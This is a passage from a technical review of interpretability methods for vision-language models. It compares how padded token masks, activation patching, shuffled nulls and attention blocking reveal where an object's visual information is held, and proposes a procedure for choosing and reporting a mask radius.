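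Masking the second ring added much less to the drop than masking the first. In the description test, the drop per masked token was about 2.6 percentage points for the object, 1.8 for the first ring and only 0.2 for the second. In the yes/no test, the first ring had the largest drop per token, at 1.7 points, compared with 1.2 for the object and 0.5 for the second ring.

These averages don't measure how much information each token holds, because Neo and colleagues always masked the object before the rings. Suppose the object's tokens and the first ring each held enough information to name the object. Masking the object alone would then change no answers, and adding the ring would make every answer wrong, so the whole effect would count toward the ring's average. If the ring were masked first, the effect would count toward the object's average instead. The researchers didn't mask a ring by itself,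 so their results can't distinguish information held only in the ring from information held in both places.

The LLaVA 1.5 figures also seem to come from far fewer than 4,318 photographs. Every description and yes/no result for the object, padded and gradient masks is a multiple of 1/39, such as 33.33% (13/39), 71.79% (28/39) and 76.92% (30/39). If the sample was 39 photographs, the second ring changed only two more descriptions, and the figure of 0.2 points per token is very uncertain.

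The results from LLaVA-Phi, a related model with a different language model, are more reliable because its yes/no figures are consistent with a sample of 488 photographs. The share of answers that became wrong rose from 28% when only the object's tokens were masked to 86% when the mask also covered one ring of tokens around them, and 95% with two rings. The large effect of the first ring is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in a small sample.

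### Padding an attention mask

Neo and colleagues also tested padding with attention masking, using the open questions and LLaVA 1.5. They stopped the last position of the prompt, which produces the answer, from attending to the object's tokens in any layer of the language model. On a scale where 1 means no effect and 0 means every answer was wrong, performance fell to 0.82 without padding, 0.67 with one ring of padding, and 0.68 with two.

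Padding the mask by one ring again made a clear difference, but adding a second ring didn't. The damage was much smaller than with mean ablation, where one ring of padding made 87% of the answers wrong. This attention mask still let the question's tokens take in information about the object and pass it on.

The effect also depended on which layers were blocked. Blocking attention to the object and one ring around it in the first ten layers had no effect, while doing so in layers 15 to 24 lowered performance to 0.82. Performance was also 0.82 when the object and the first ring were the only parts of the image the last position could attend to, so the rest of the image also contributed.

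### Why padding adds less for larger objects

In *CircuitProbe*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on video, with questions about what people did with objects and in what order. They kept only examples that the model answered correctly at first and got wrong when they masked the crucial object. For open questions, the table shows the percentage of correct answers that each mask removed.

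| Model | Object (354 tokens) | One ring (476) | Two rings (634) | Random (900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT, image version | 81.9 | 90.0 | 90.7 | 10.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, video version | 82.7 | 87.5 | 92.6 | 10.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, image version | 59.5 | 66.4 | 69.1 | 14.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, video version | 39.2 | 47.4 | 48.3 | 9.6 |

Here the object's own tokens account for most of the loss. Padding mattered more for yes/no questions, where the loss averaged 36% for the object alone, 49% with one ring and 55% with two. Part of the first ring's effect may come from the object's own pixels. Zhang and colleagues counted a token as part of the object only if its patch lay completely inside the bounding box, so patches on the edge of the box went into the first ring.

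They also tested what information the mask had removed by replacing the object's tokens with the language model's vector for the object's name, such as "towel". This raised the accuracy of LLaVA-NeXT's video version on open questions from 17.3% to 82.9%, while inserting the wrong name lowered accuracy. Most of the drop in accuracy from masking therefore came from losing the object's identity, not from a general disruption of the model.

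*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, from May 2026, returns to photographs, with 2,248 objects in 1,720 COCO pictures. It tests whether a model can name an object when listing everything in the picture, and whether it can locate the object by giving its bounding box coordinates. The location score is the share of boxes that overlap sufficiently with the correct box, averaged over three overlap thresholds. As in the earlier experiments, the mask replaces tokens after the projector with an average vector.

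| Mask | LLaVA 7B, name | LLaVA 7B, locate | LLaVA 13B, name | LLaVA 13B, locate | InternVL3.5, name | InternVL3.5, locate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 35.3 | 65.3 | 47.0 | 83.3 | 72.6 |
| Object minus two outer layers | 57.8 | 34.7 | 65.2 | 47.1 | 83.4 | 72.7 |
| Object minus one outer layer | 55.3 | 31.7 | 65.5 | 43.7 | 81.9 | 72.4 |
| Object | 19.4 | 5.9 | 31.4 | 7.4 | 33.2 | 11.3 |
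| Object and one ring | 11.3 | 0.7 | 15.1 | 0.6 | 23.7 | 3.8 |
| Object and two rings | 10.6 | 0.3 | 12.5 | 0.3 | 20.7 | 2.0 |

The location of the masked tokens matters far more than their number. In LLaVA 7B, masking the 8% of tokens at the object's position lowered the naming score to 19.4. Masking the 48% with the highest integrated gradients lowered it only to 32.3, and masking a random 48% lowered it to 54.8.

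Masking the first ring did much less damage here than in Neo and colleagues' experiment. To compare the studies, we can calculate how much each step added to the total damage from masking the object and two rings.

| Experiment | First-ring tokens per object token | Object | First ring | Second ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neo and colleagues, LLaVA 1.5, description | 1.7 | 43% | 50% | 7% |
| *Mechanisms of Object Localization*, LLaVA 7B, naming | 0.8 | 81% | 17% | 1% |
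| *Mechanisms of Object Localization*, LLaVA 13B, naming | 0.8 | 64% | 31% | 5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, LLaVA-NeXT image version, open questions | 0.3 | 90% | 9% | 1% |

Object size probably explains much of the difference. A 3 by 3 object has nine tokens and the square ring around it has 16, so adding one ring nearly triples the mask. For a 10 by 10 object, one ring adds 44 tokens to the original 100. The studies also used different models, questions and rules for selecting tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate size. Still, it suggests that the large effect of padding in Neo and colleagues' experiment may not carry over to objects that fill more of the picture.

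### Masks smaller than the object

Masking only an object's core had surprisingly little effect. In LLaVA 7B, the naming score fell from 58.1 with no mask to 55.3 with a mask that had one outer layer removed. Masking the whole object lowered it to 19.4. *Mechanisms of Object Localization* concludes that the essential information lies within the object's boundaries.

The results suggest that the object's outer tokens and its surroundings are usually enough without its core. They don't show that the core holds little information. The core might also be enough without the outer tokens, but the study didn't mask the outer layer alone.

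The shrunken masks cover far fewer tokens, which helps explain the small effect. In LLaVA, the outer layer contains more than half of the masked tokens on average, so the smaller mask leaves most of the object in place. Shrinking can also remove a small object's mask entirely. If a square object is four tokens wide, removing two layers from its mask leaves no tokens masked, so the model's answer can't change.

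Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in August 2026 with a different set of 614 photographs, each showing a target object beside a reference object, such as two household items on a table. They asked models to locate both objects. Qwen2.5-VL's score for locating the target was 84.5 without a mask, 84.6 when the mask covered only the target's core, 19.6 when it covered the whole target, and 2.6 when it also had one ring of padding.

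Masking the target barely affected how well the model located the reference object (the score fell from 86.6 to 86.3). Both studies therefore indicate that a model needs an object's own tokens to locate it, especially when the mask reaches the object's outer layer. The surrounding tokens also help, but they can't replace the object's own.

### Spatial relations survive the object mask

Liu and colleagues also asked the models how the two objects were arranged, such as whether the target was to the left of the reference or behind it. Each question had four possible answers. Without any mask, Qwen2.5-VL answered 96.1% correctly and LLaVA 7B answered 24.8% correctly, which is about the same as guessing. Masking therefore reveals nothing about how LLaVA 7B judges relations.

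| Mask | Qwen2.5-VL, locating the target | Qwen2.5-VL, relation | Relation with as many random tokens masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 96.1 | — |
| Target minus one outer layer | 84.6 | 95.9 | 96.0 |
| Target | 19.6 | 94.8 | 95.4 |
| Target and one ring | 2.6 | 89.7 | 94.5 |

Masking the target's own tokens hardly affected the model's answers about the relation. It lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points more than masking the same number of random tokens. Adding one ring of padding to the mask widened that difference to 4.8 points, though the model still answered nearly 90% of the questions correctly. Results were similar for the reference object, with 95.8% correct when only the object was masked and 92.8% with one ring of padding.

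Liu and colleagues conclude that the model relies on the rough layout of the scene and does not need the objects' exact boundaries. This fits the results, but the mask itself may also help the model. A group of average vectors leaves a blank area where the target was, and the model may be able to infer the target's position from it. The position of the reference object is also a clue. If a photograph contains two objects and the visible one is on the far right, the other is probably to its left.

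Blocking attention reduced accuracy more than masking tokens did. When the researchers stopped text tokens from attending to object tokens in every layer, LLaVA 13B's accuracy on relations fell towards chance, and Qwen2.5-VL also had its largest drop. Such a block keeps the text tokens from using the gap that a mask would leave, or anything that later layers write into it. If the block covered both objects at once, that could also explain the larger drop, since the token masks covered only one object at a time.

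These results show that the information essential for locating an object lies within the object. But Qwen2.5-VL can usually judge a relation between two objects without the tokens of one of them, as long as the other object and the surrounding scene remain. How much padding a mask needs depends on the question as well as on the model.

### The top of a bar and its unchanged body

A bar chart allows a more precise test, because a researcher can change one value and know exactly which pixels changed. Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, made 500 pairs of charts in which one bar differed in height by one axis step, for example from 20 in the original to 25 in the altered chart. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5 both read every chart in these pairs correctly.

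The researchers used activation patching to put the original chart's vectors into a run on the altered chart, at chosen positions just after the projector. The test is the reverse of a mask, since it measures how much of the original answer a group of tokens can restore. They calculated the model's preference M as the log-probability of the original answer minus that of the altered answer, then scored the patch as:

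R = (M_patched − M_altered) / (M_original − M_altered)

A score of 1 means that patching fully restored the preference for the original answer. They patched either the changed region at the top of the bar or the bar's body, which was identical in both charts. For Qwen2.5-VL, they also tried expanding each chosen token to a 3 by 3 block.

| Model and selection | Tokens, changed top | Restored by top | Tokens, unchanged body | Restored by body |
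|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 21.8 | 0.78 | 53.2 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 by 3 blocks | 47.0 | 0.91 | 97.6 | 0.42 |
| InternVL3.5 | 5.3 | 0.94 | 11.1 | 0.49 |

The changed top restored far more than the body, even though it had fewer than half as many tokens. Expanding it to 3 by 3 blocks raised its score by 0.13. The added tokens again contributed less, restoring about 0.005 each compared with about 0.036 per token in the original selection.

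The expansion divides the grid into fixed 3 by 3 blocks and selects every block that contains a chosen token. This differs slightly from a box radius of 1, because a token in the corner of its block gains two rows and two columns of neighbours on the sides facing into the block and none on the opposite sides. In a separate test on the chart's legend, the same expansion roughly doubled the number of tokens but added only 0.013, because the original selection had already restored nearly everything.

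The body's score is more puzzling. Its tokens restored between a third and a half of the original preference, even though its pixels are the same in both charts. The encoder may have copied information about the bar's height into those tokens. Some of the "body" tokens may also have covered pixels that had changed.

Niu and colleagues selected every token that overlapped a region by at least one pixel, so a token that straddled the boundary between the changed top and the body belonged to both selections. These boundary tokens are especially informative because they show the top edge of the bar in the chart where it is shorter, and solid colour in the other chart.

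The average region sizes give a rough estimate of how many tokens this affects. A bar in Qwen2.5-VL's charts was about three tokens wide and usually touched four columns, because it rarely lined up with the grid. About four of the body's 53 tokens, or 8%, would therefore have been on the boundary. In InternVL3.5, each token covers a larger part of the chart, so about two of the body's 11 tokens, or 18%, would have been on the boundary. Qwen2.5-VL's 3 by 3 blocks cover the same fraction of the chart as InternVL3.5's tokens, so the share would be similar for those blocks.

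The body's score was lowest, at 0.33, where it had the smallest share of boundary tokens, and rose to 0.42 and 0.49 in the two settings where that share was larger. We would expect this if boundary tokens explained part of the effect, but the wider selection also added other neighbours, and InternVL3.5 is a different model.

The scores for the top and body also add up to more than the score for the whole bar (1.33 compared with 0.95 when using 3 by 3 blocks). Tokens that belong to both selections could cause this excess, but so could copies of the same information in different tokens. Niu and colleagues didn't repeat the test without the shared tokens. Boundary tokens probably explain some of the body's score, but the experiment can't show whether they explain all of it.

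### When a wider mask doesn't help

InternVL3.5 receives each object both in a thumbnail and in more detailed tiles. *Mechanisms of Object Localization* masked the object only in the tiles, which lowered the location score from 72.6 to 62.9. Adding one ring of padding to the mask barely changed the score (63.2), because padding in the tiles can't remove the object from the thumbnail.

The naming results show how well one view can make up for the loss of the other. Masking the object only in the thumbnail lowered the naming score by 9.5 points, and masking it only in the tiles lowered it by 6.6. Masking it in both lowered the score by 50.1 points, about three times the sum of the separate effects.

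Young's attempt to hide private details on medical bills is harder to interpret. Each of the 100 synthetic bills contained seven details, and Young checked whether the exact text of each appeared in the output of DeepSeek-OCR, the document-reading model. With a mask radius of 1, 2 or 3, patients' names, birth dates and addresses always disappeared, but medical record numbers, social security numbers, email addresses and account numbers never did. All three radii therefore removed 42.9% of the details.

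According to Young, the language model inferred the missing numbers from their context. But if the model produced the right digits on every bill, it almost certainly got them from the image. A model could guess that a medical record number belongs after its label, and might even guess the right format, but it couldn't reliably guess an arbitrary social security number, and Young counted only exact matches.

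The digits could have survived in several ways. The main experiment masked only one of DeepSeek-OCR's two vision encoders, so the other could still process the number. Masking both encoders gave the same result, but the mask on the first encoder was applied after its last block of layers, when the digits could already have spread to other tokens. The description of the grid is also inconsistent, so the masks may have missed some of the text. A larger radius might not fix any of these problems.

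Young also tried masks after the two encoders' outputs had merged. The masks reportedly covered up to 99% of the tokens but removed only three details, and the output stayed at about its usual length. It is hard to see how a model could read four exact identifiers from the remaining 1%. The paper gives 75 to 99 as both the percentage and the number of tokens covered, which can be right only if there were 100 tokens in total. If there were more, the masks covered much less of the page than the percentages suggest.

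Masking may not explain even the three details that disappeared. The score counts a detail as removed whenever its exact text is missing from the output, and the results don't include an unmasked run. If the model normally splits an address over two lines or writes a birth date in a different format, that detail would count as removed even without a mask.

A simple control would be to change an account number on the bill and apply the same mask again. If the model output the new number, it must still be getting it from the image. If it output the old number or an unrelated one, the digits would have to come from somewhere else.

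## What can a padded mask miss, and what can it remove by mistake?

If a model fails more often when a mask grows by one ring, there are several possible explanations. The object's content may have spread into that ring's tokens. The ring may also have shown part of the object, or part of the scene that helps the model recognise it, and a larger mask may do more harm whatever it covers. Comparing a small mask with a larger one can't separate these explanations.

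### Damage without a leak

The simplest alternative explanation is that the ring contained some of the object's pixels. A dog's ear might reach a few pixels into a patch outside the mask, or a hand-drawn outline might cut off the tip of its tail. Padding the mask then removes direct evidence of the dog. To rule this out, a researcher can count every patch within a few pixels of the outline as part of the object and start the ring beyond those patches.

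Models also use an object's surroundings to recognise it. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, blacked out objects in photographs before the encoder ran, so no token could hold a copy of the hidden pixels. The photographs came from POPE, a benchmark that tests whether models claim to see objects that aren't there, but this test used only photographs that contained the object. Averaged over seven models, the share of "yes" answers was 96% for the original photographs, 82% when black covered only the object, and 62% when a black rectangle covered its bounding box. For LLaVA 1.5, the figures were 97%, 87% and 71%.

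The larger mask had the larger effect, even though the blacked-out pixels had left no copies in other tokens. The rectangle hid the object's immediate surroundings and its silhouette, which a black shape preserves. In another test, the researchers replaced the object with an unrelated one in 117 photographs. LLaVA 1.5 still answered that the original object was there 63% of the time, so the rest of the scene can apparently lead the model to answer "yes" without the object or its silhouette.

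Context can also mislead a model. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) reports that a fitting scene helps models identify an object, especially when noise covers it, while an unsuitable scene interferes. Vilas and colleagues found that LLaVA recognised 62% of objects in full scenes and 71% with the background removed, whereas the background helped InternVL3.5. Padding a mask also removes context, so its effect could look larger or smaller than the leak itself.

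The padding may also cover a second object that the question depends on. When Neo and colleagues asked what was on the bed, padding the mask around the object would have erased some of the bed, so the model may no longer have been able to locate the area the question referred to. This might partly explain why padding did the most damage on their open questions.

Their results without padding give better evidence of a leak. In all the photographs they kept, the model missed the object when noise covered its pixels, but usually still recognised it when they masked only its tokens after the projector. The surroundings were visible in both tests, so they are unlikely to explain these answers alone. Either other tokens held content from the object's pixels, or the mask missed patches that showed part of it. But noise can mislead a model in ways an average vector doesn't, so in some of these photographs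 the surroundings may have been enough for the model to identify the object.

### Inputs that no photograph would produce

Mean ablation puts the same vector at every masked position. Even an image of a plain wall probably wouldn't produce a block of 60 identical tokens, and a larger mask takes the language model's input further from its training data. Some of the damage from padding could come from this unusual input.

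*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that three common ways of editing a model's internal states all produced states that differed measurably from natural ones. Such a difference is harmless if it doesn't affect what later layers compute, but it can also activate parts of the network that natural inputs never use.

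They illustrate this with a tiny network that receives four numbers and has three units. The network classifies an input as A if any unit is active, and as B otherwise. Its third unit is active only if

x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ > 0

The natural inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for B. None of them activates the third unit. The average difference between A and B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the sum is 0.5. The network then classifies the input as A, but only because of a unit that plays no part in recognising natural A inputs. A researcher who looked only at the classification would wrongly think she had found how the network distinguishes the classes.

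An edit can also have no effect in one context and change the answer in another. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how far an edit moves the internal states from natural ones and testing the edit in different contexts. They didn't test mean ablation of patch tokens, so it is unknown how much these problems affect padded masks. One check is to fill the padded mask with tokens from real wall or grass in another photograph. If the mask still does as much damage, filling it with identical vectors is unlikely to have been the cause.

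### Why scattered tokens are a weak control

Many studies compare applying a padded mask with masking an equal number of random tokens, which tests whether the number of masked tokens alone explains the damage. But masking scattered tokens leaves most of their neighbours in place, and those neighbours may show the same object or hold copies of the missing content.

Randomly removing image tokens can have little effect on accuracy. Lan and colleagues dropped tokens after the encoder and projector, then tested vision-language models on 300 POPE questions. Removing 75% of the tokens lowered the accuracy of LLaVA 1.5 and Qwen3-VL-4B by only about 3%. Two larger models, Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma 3 12B, did slightly better with 25% of the tokens removed than with all of them present.

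At a removal rate of 75%, a token and all eight of its neighbours have a 0.75⁹, or about 7.5%, chance of all disappearing, so at least one token survives in more than 90% of 3 by 3 neighbourhoods. The same researchers also blacked out the top half and bottom-left quarter of each picture, a connected region covering 75% of it. LLaVA 1.5's accuracy fell from 94% to 76%, where guessing would give 50%. They applied this mask before the encoder, so the arrangement of the missing patches may explain only part of the gap.

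In Neo and colleagues' experiment, a random set of 60 tokens would have included only about 1.3 of the object's 12.6 tokens on average. Even masking 250 random tokens, 43% of the image, changed none of LLaVA 1.5's yes/no answers. Because random masking has so little effect, almost any compact mask can look important in comparison.

Wyatt, Willoughby and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token* when measuring which tokens matter to vision transformers. They ran a model 1,000 times, each time on a different tenth of its patch tokens, and compared the runs that included a given token with those that didn't. They selected the tokens in square blocks because scattered selections generally changed the prediction too little.

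### Controls that match the mask

A better control is a mask of the same shape and size on another part of the photograph, away from other objects that matter to the question. The researcher should try several positions, because a mask could happen to cover a register-like token. Wyatt and colleagues found that removing such tokens inside the encoder can make a model's predictions collapse. In the encoder SigLIP 2, which forms them among its ordinary patch tokens, protecting the five tokens with the longest vectors reduced the importance assigned to areas outside the object by up to 62%.

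Masking only the ring tests whether the model needs it while the object's own tokens are present. If D is the drop in accuracy from each mask, the extra damage from masking both is:

I = D(object and ring) − D(object) − D(ring)

A positive value suggests that the object and the ring can substitute for each other. To test the object's edge separately, the researcher can mask only the object's core, then mask an equal number of edge tokens instead, and compare the results.

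The most direct test replaces the ring's content instead of erasing it. The researcher replaces the object in the photograph with plausible background and runs the encoder again. She then masks the object's tokens in the original run and swaps in the ring's tokens from the second run. The new ring still contains information about the scene, but none from the object's pixels. If the model now fails as often as it does with the whole ring erased, the original ring probably held information from the object. If it does as well as it does with only the object masked, the padding probably did damage by removing information about the scene.

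| Control | Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same-shaped mask elsewhere | As much damage as the padded mask | The hole itself is harmful |
| Same-shaped mask elsewhere | Little damage | The location matters, because of a leak, context or stray pixels |
| Ring only | Little damage, but much more when added to the object mask | The ring and the object can stand in for each other |
| Ring only | Much damage | The model needs the ring even with the object present |
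| Core and edge masks of equal size | More damage at the edge | Much of the evidence is near the outline |
| Ring from the painted-out photograph | As much damage as erasing the ring | The ring held content from the object |

### Changing a token without removing its content

Another control makes a change of the same size but with the wrong content. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* applies this to whole network layers rather than patch tokens. Replacing a layer's output x with its average m is the same as adding the difference Δ = m − x. The control, called a size-matched null, adds the same numbers in a shuffled order. This change has the same size and enters the network at the same place, but it no longer removes what the layer computed.

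In one version of MambaVision, a network that combines attention with another way of mixing tokens, ablating one layer lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, more than ablating any other layer. The shuffled change lowered accuracy by 1.29 points, so the network seems to be sensitive to any change of that size there. Someone using an ordinary analysis would instead conclude that this layer was the most important. The test can also detect lost content. In DeiT-Small, an ordinary vision transformer, ablating a layer lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled change did.

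For a padded mask, the researcher would calculate m − x for each masked token, shuffle its values, and add the result to that token. She should use the same shuffle for every token in the mask, because changes that point in similar directions can reinforce each other. In the MambaVision experiment, changing all six attention layers at once lowered the score by 4.2 points with separate shuffles, 7.8 with shared ones, and 20.6 with real ablation. Shared shuffles also reproduced most of the extra damage from ablating pairs of layers. A positive I for an object and its ring is therefore weak evidence until the researcher calculates the same figure for the shuffled changes.

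A single shuffle can give a misleading result. For one layer of another vision transformer, the difference between real ablation and the null was 1.65 points with one shuffle but only 0.32 when averaged over ten. Shuffling can also put large numbers in positions that normally hold small ones. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the null did 10.1 points of damage, compared with 1.4 for real ablation. The researchers therefore ran a second null that leaves every number in place but flips the sign of about half.

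If a padded mask does more damage than both nulls, the lost content matters. That content could still be scene context, so the painted-out ring is still needed alongside this control.

### When the information forms a strip

Padding assumes that the relevant information lies close to the object. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, found a case where this assumption fails. They showed Qwen2-VL three coloured squares in a row or column and asked for the colour of the square on one side of the middle one.

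For example, suppose the squares are red, green and blue from left to right, and a second picture shows them in the opposite order. The researchers replaced the red square's tokens on the left of the first picture with the red square's tokens from the right of the second. They also replaced the blue square's tokens on the right of the first picture with those from the left of the second. The colour at each position stayed the same. If the model relied on information about position in the new tokens, it would now answer "blue" when asked which square is to the left of the green one.

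Swapping only the squares' tokens did not reliably change the answer at any layer. The answer switched when the researchers also swapped the strip of background in line with each square, either just after the projector or in the language model's layers up to layer 24. They found the same contrast with other shapes, pictures of objects and realistic backgrounds.

A probe trained only on the squares' tokens to recognise left, middle and right also worked on background tokens above and below the squares. When the squares lay on a diagonal, the probe's predictions formed diagonal bands.

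A box mask would fit these strips badly. Qwen2-VL divided the picture into a grid of 12 by 12 tokens, where each square fills 2 by 2 tokens and each strip is four columns wide. A box with a radius of 1 token around a square covers 16 tokens, a third of a full-height strip. If the row of squares is vertically centred, the box needs a radius of 5 to reach the top and bottom of the picture. A box that size around the left square would also cover the middle square, which the question refers to.

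Swapping strips instead of squares changes the number of tokens as well as the shape. The two full-height strips cover two-thirds of Qwen2-VL's grid, while the two squares cover only eight tokens. The number of tokens alone seems unlikely to explain the result, because the strips in Gemma 3 and Pixtral were only as wide as the squares, and swapping them still worked in most settings. Swapping a compact block around each square, with as many tokens as a strip, would be a better test of shape.

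### Where the strips come from

The strips may not be content that spread from the squares. Cui and colleagues trained separate probes at several layers of each encoder. The table gives the average probability the probes assigned to a square's position when applied to background tokens in that square's strip and to tokens elsewhere.

| Encoder layer | Gemma 3, strip | Gemma 3, elsewhere | Qwen2-VL, strip | Qwen2-VL, elsewhere |
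|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.25 |

In Gemma 3, the strips exist before the first attention layer because the encoder adds a position embedding to every token at the input. Tokens in the same column share some of this position information without copying it from one another. Qwen2-VL's encoder supplies positions only through attention, and its strips form over the first five to ten layers. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) found a similar difference. With position embeddings at the input, restoring one component of the first layer recovered 80–83% of the positional structure lost in a corrupted run. The structure built up over several layers when positions were supplied inside attention instead.

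The stage of the swap mattered too. In Qwen3-VL, swapping strips just after the projector had no effect, but swapping them from layer 1 of the language model onwards did. This model also sends features from intermediate encoder layers directly into the language model's early layers. A mask applied only after the projector would not remove those features, whatever its radius. In Pixtral, the swap had an effect only in layers 8 to 17, which suggests that the language model computed the order itself.

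Qwen2-VL's language model can also partly restore missing order information. The researchers replaced the background tokens with those from an empty picture, and each square's tokens with those from a picture of a single square of the same colour in the centre. The model still answered 60% of questions about the squares correctly, compared with 33% for guessing. Order information reappeared in the squares' tokens in the language model's middle layers.

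On natural photographs, Cui and colleagues strengthened the probe's directions in every image token. This corrected 43% of a smaller Qwen2-VL model's mistakes about spatial relations, while strengthening random directions corrected 13%. The information evidently matters in photographs, but the test changed every token, so it can't show whether the information forms strips there.

These experiments concern information about position, and other information, such as the colour of a dog's nose, may spread quite differently. A padded mask can also miss content held in distant background and register-like tokens.

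### Choosing and reporting a radius

No single radius suits every model and question, but a researcher can choose one systematically:

1. Decide how to select the object's tokens, where to apply the mask and what to replace the tokens with. Then paint the object out of each photograph and keep only those in which the model can no longer answer.
2. Set aside some photographs for choosing the radius. Decide in advance how small an increase in damage to ignore, using the variation between control masks as a guide.
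3. Increase the radius from 0 until the mask would reach another object that the question depends on. At each step, run same-sized masks elsewhere and at least ten shuffled nulls. Record the probability of the correct answer as well as the answer itself, because Lan and colleagues found that a model's support for an answer can weaken without the answer changing.
4. Subtract the damage done by the stronger control and choose the smallest radius at which the difference levels off. Suppose radii of 0, 1, 2 and 3 make 30%, 60%, 66% and 72% of answers wrong, while the control makes 2%, 5%, 11% and 17% wrong. The differences are 28, 55, 55 and 55 points, so the radius should be 1.
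5. At that radius, mask the ring alone and try the ring from the painted-out photograph. Without the second test, the result supports only the claim that the area around the object matters.
6. Mask the same number of tokens in a different arrangement, such as a row or column through the object. If this does more damage, the neighbourhood is probably the wrong shape.
7. Repeat the comparison on the remaining photographs and report the results for every radius, not only the chosen one. Include the mask's shape, the grid size, the average number of masked tokens and the choices from step 1.

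If the difference keeps growing until the mask reaches something else the question depends on, the experiment hasn't found a suitable radius, and choosing the largest radius tested would hide that.

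## When is it better to block the mixing than to widen the mask?

A padded mask covers copies of a patch's content after attention has made them. If some copies are far from the patch, a larger radius may erase much of the scene and still miss them. Blocking other tokens from attending to the patch prevents the copies from being made. This is usually better when the question is about the pixels, such as whether LLaVA 1.5 needs the nose patch to answer "pink". It is worse for finding out where a model normally holds that information, because it changes where the information goes.

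Neither approach removes redundancy, since the ears still show a dog.

### Removing the patch before the first layer

Replacing a patch's pixels or dropping its token before the first layer prevents the patch's original information from leaking into other tokens. Dropping the token also prevents other tokens from refilling it. Neither method requires choosing a mask radius.

A patch whose pixels are replaced with black still becomes a token with its own key and value, so the other tokens attend to it and take in some of that value. If 100 of the 577 tokens in LLaVA 1.5's encoder came from black patches and all tokens received equal attention, the black patches would get 17% of it. Filling the patches with grey or the mean colour has the same problem.

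Hosseini and colleagues asked models whether completely black pictures contained particular objects from COCO. Qwen2-VL answered yes 5.5% of the time and Llama 3.2 4.0%, while LLaVA 1.6 never did. The wording of the question probably contributes. In a related test, taking the majority answer over several phrasings lowered the rate to zero, from 3.3% for Qwen2-VL and 7.0% for Llama 3.2.

A model can learn to treat a blank patch as missing. Covert and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers on pictures with random patches set to zero. These classifiers performed about as well with missing patches as classifiers fine-tuned with attention masking. An ordinary model hasn't had this training, so a researcher who uses blank patches should try several colours and check that the result doesn't depend on the choice.

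### A hole still has an outline

Dropping tokens avoids the colour problem, but the remaining tokens keep their position embeddings, so the shape of the missing region is still evidence of what was removed, such as a giraffe.

Covert and colleagues encountered this when they compared ways of ranking patches by importance. They removed the top-ranked patches from every picture, retrained a classifier on what was left, and measured its accuracy. A good ranking should make accuracy fall quickly. Several other methods did better than theirs on this test, apparently because the patches their method removed traced the object so well that the retrained classifier could use the shape of the hole. When they retrained without position embeddings, which hides the shape, their ranking made accuracy fall fastest when they removed only a few patches.

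A classifier retrained on images with holes can learn what the holes indicate. A model not trained on such images has less chance to use a hole's outline, but the hole can still affect its answer. Hosseini and colleagues dropped an object's tokens before the encoder and asked whether the object was there. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for COCO photographs with few misleading cues in the background.

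| Model | Photographs without the object | Object's tokens dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 1.8% | 15.1% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3.8% | 15.1% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 2.7% | 16.4% |

Hosseini and colleagues suggest that the pictures with dropped tokens are unlike anything in the models' training data. The object's outline could also contribute, and so could the scene, since a street that had a fire hydrant on it probably looks more like a place for one than a random photograph does. Dropping a rectangle around the object would hide the outline but remove more of the scene.

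### Blocking attention in every layer

Attention masking can have the same effect as dropping tokens while leaving the sequence intact. Covert and colleagues use a matrix S with a row and a column for every token. A column contains only ones if other tokens may attend to that token, and only zeros if they may not. For three tokens on the dog's cheek, nose and ear, with the nose masked, every row of S is (1, 0, 1). Each head then calculates its weights as

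A = softmax((QKᵀ − (1 − S) · ∞) / √dₕ)

Q and K hold the queries and keys of all the tokens. Code uses a very large number in place of infinity. If the cheek token would normally give weights of 0.5 to itself, 0.3 to the nose and 0.2 to the ear, blocking the nose changes these weights to 0.71, 0 and 0.29.

Masking the nose token in every layer keeps information from the nose's pixels out of all the other tokens. Before the first layer, only the nose token depends on those pixels. In that layer, every other token adds up values from the unmasked tokens only, and the nose's key doesn't affect their weights because exp(−∞) is zero. The MLP then processes each token separately, so the nose token is still the only one that depends on the nose's pixels. The same argument applies to every later layer.

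This argument holds only if the mask is applied in every layer. If masking starts at layer 5, the first four layers may already have copied the token's information into other tokens. The argument also covers only attention. Qwen2-VL later merges patches in blocks of four, which would combine a masked token with its unmasked neighbours, so Hosseini and colleagues removed whole blocks.

Blocking the mixing doesn't remove the nose token's original content. This doesn't matter in a classifier that uses only the class token, but in LLaVA 1.5 the language model would receive the nose token and might still output "pink". The researcher must therefore extend the mask into the language model or discard the token before it gets there.

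A small change to the matrix would turn this problem into a test for outward leaks. Suppose the researcher lets the nose token attend to itself but still stops every other token in the encoder from attending to it. Only the nose token then holds the colour, so if she mean-ablates it after the projector, the model should no longer be able to answer "pink". If the model still answers "pink" after the same ablation in an ordinary run, the likely reason is that the encoder copied the colour to other tokens.

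### Why Covert and colleagues fine-tuned their models

Blocking attention is exact, but the model may handle the result badly. When Covert and colleagues removed random patches from images, most methods changed the predictions only slightly until about a quarter of the patches were gone. Beyond that, the predictions of models without fine-tuning drifted further from the originals as more patches were removed.

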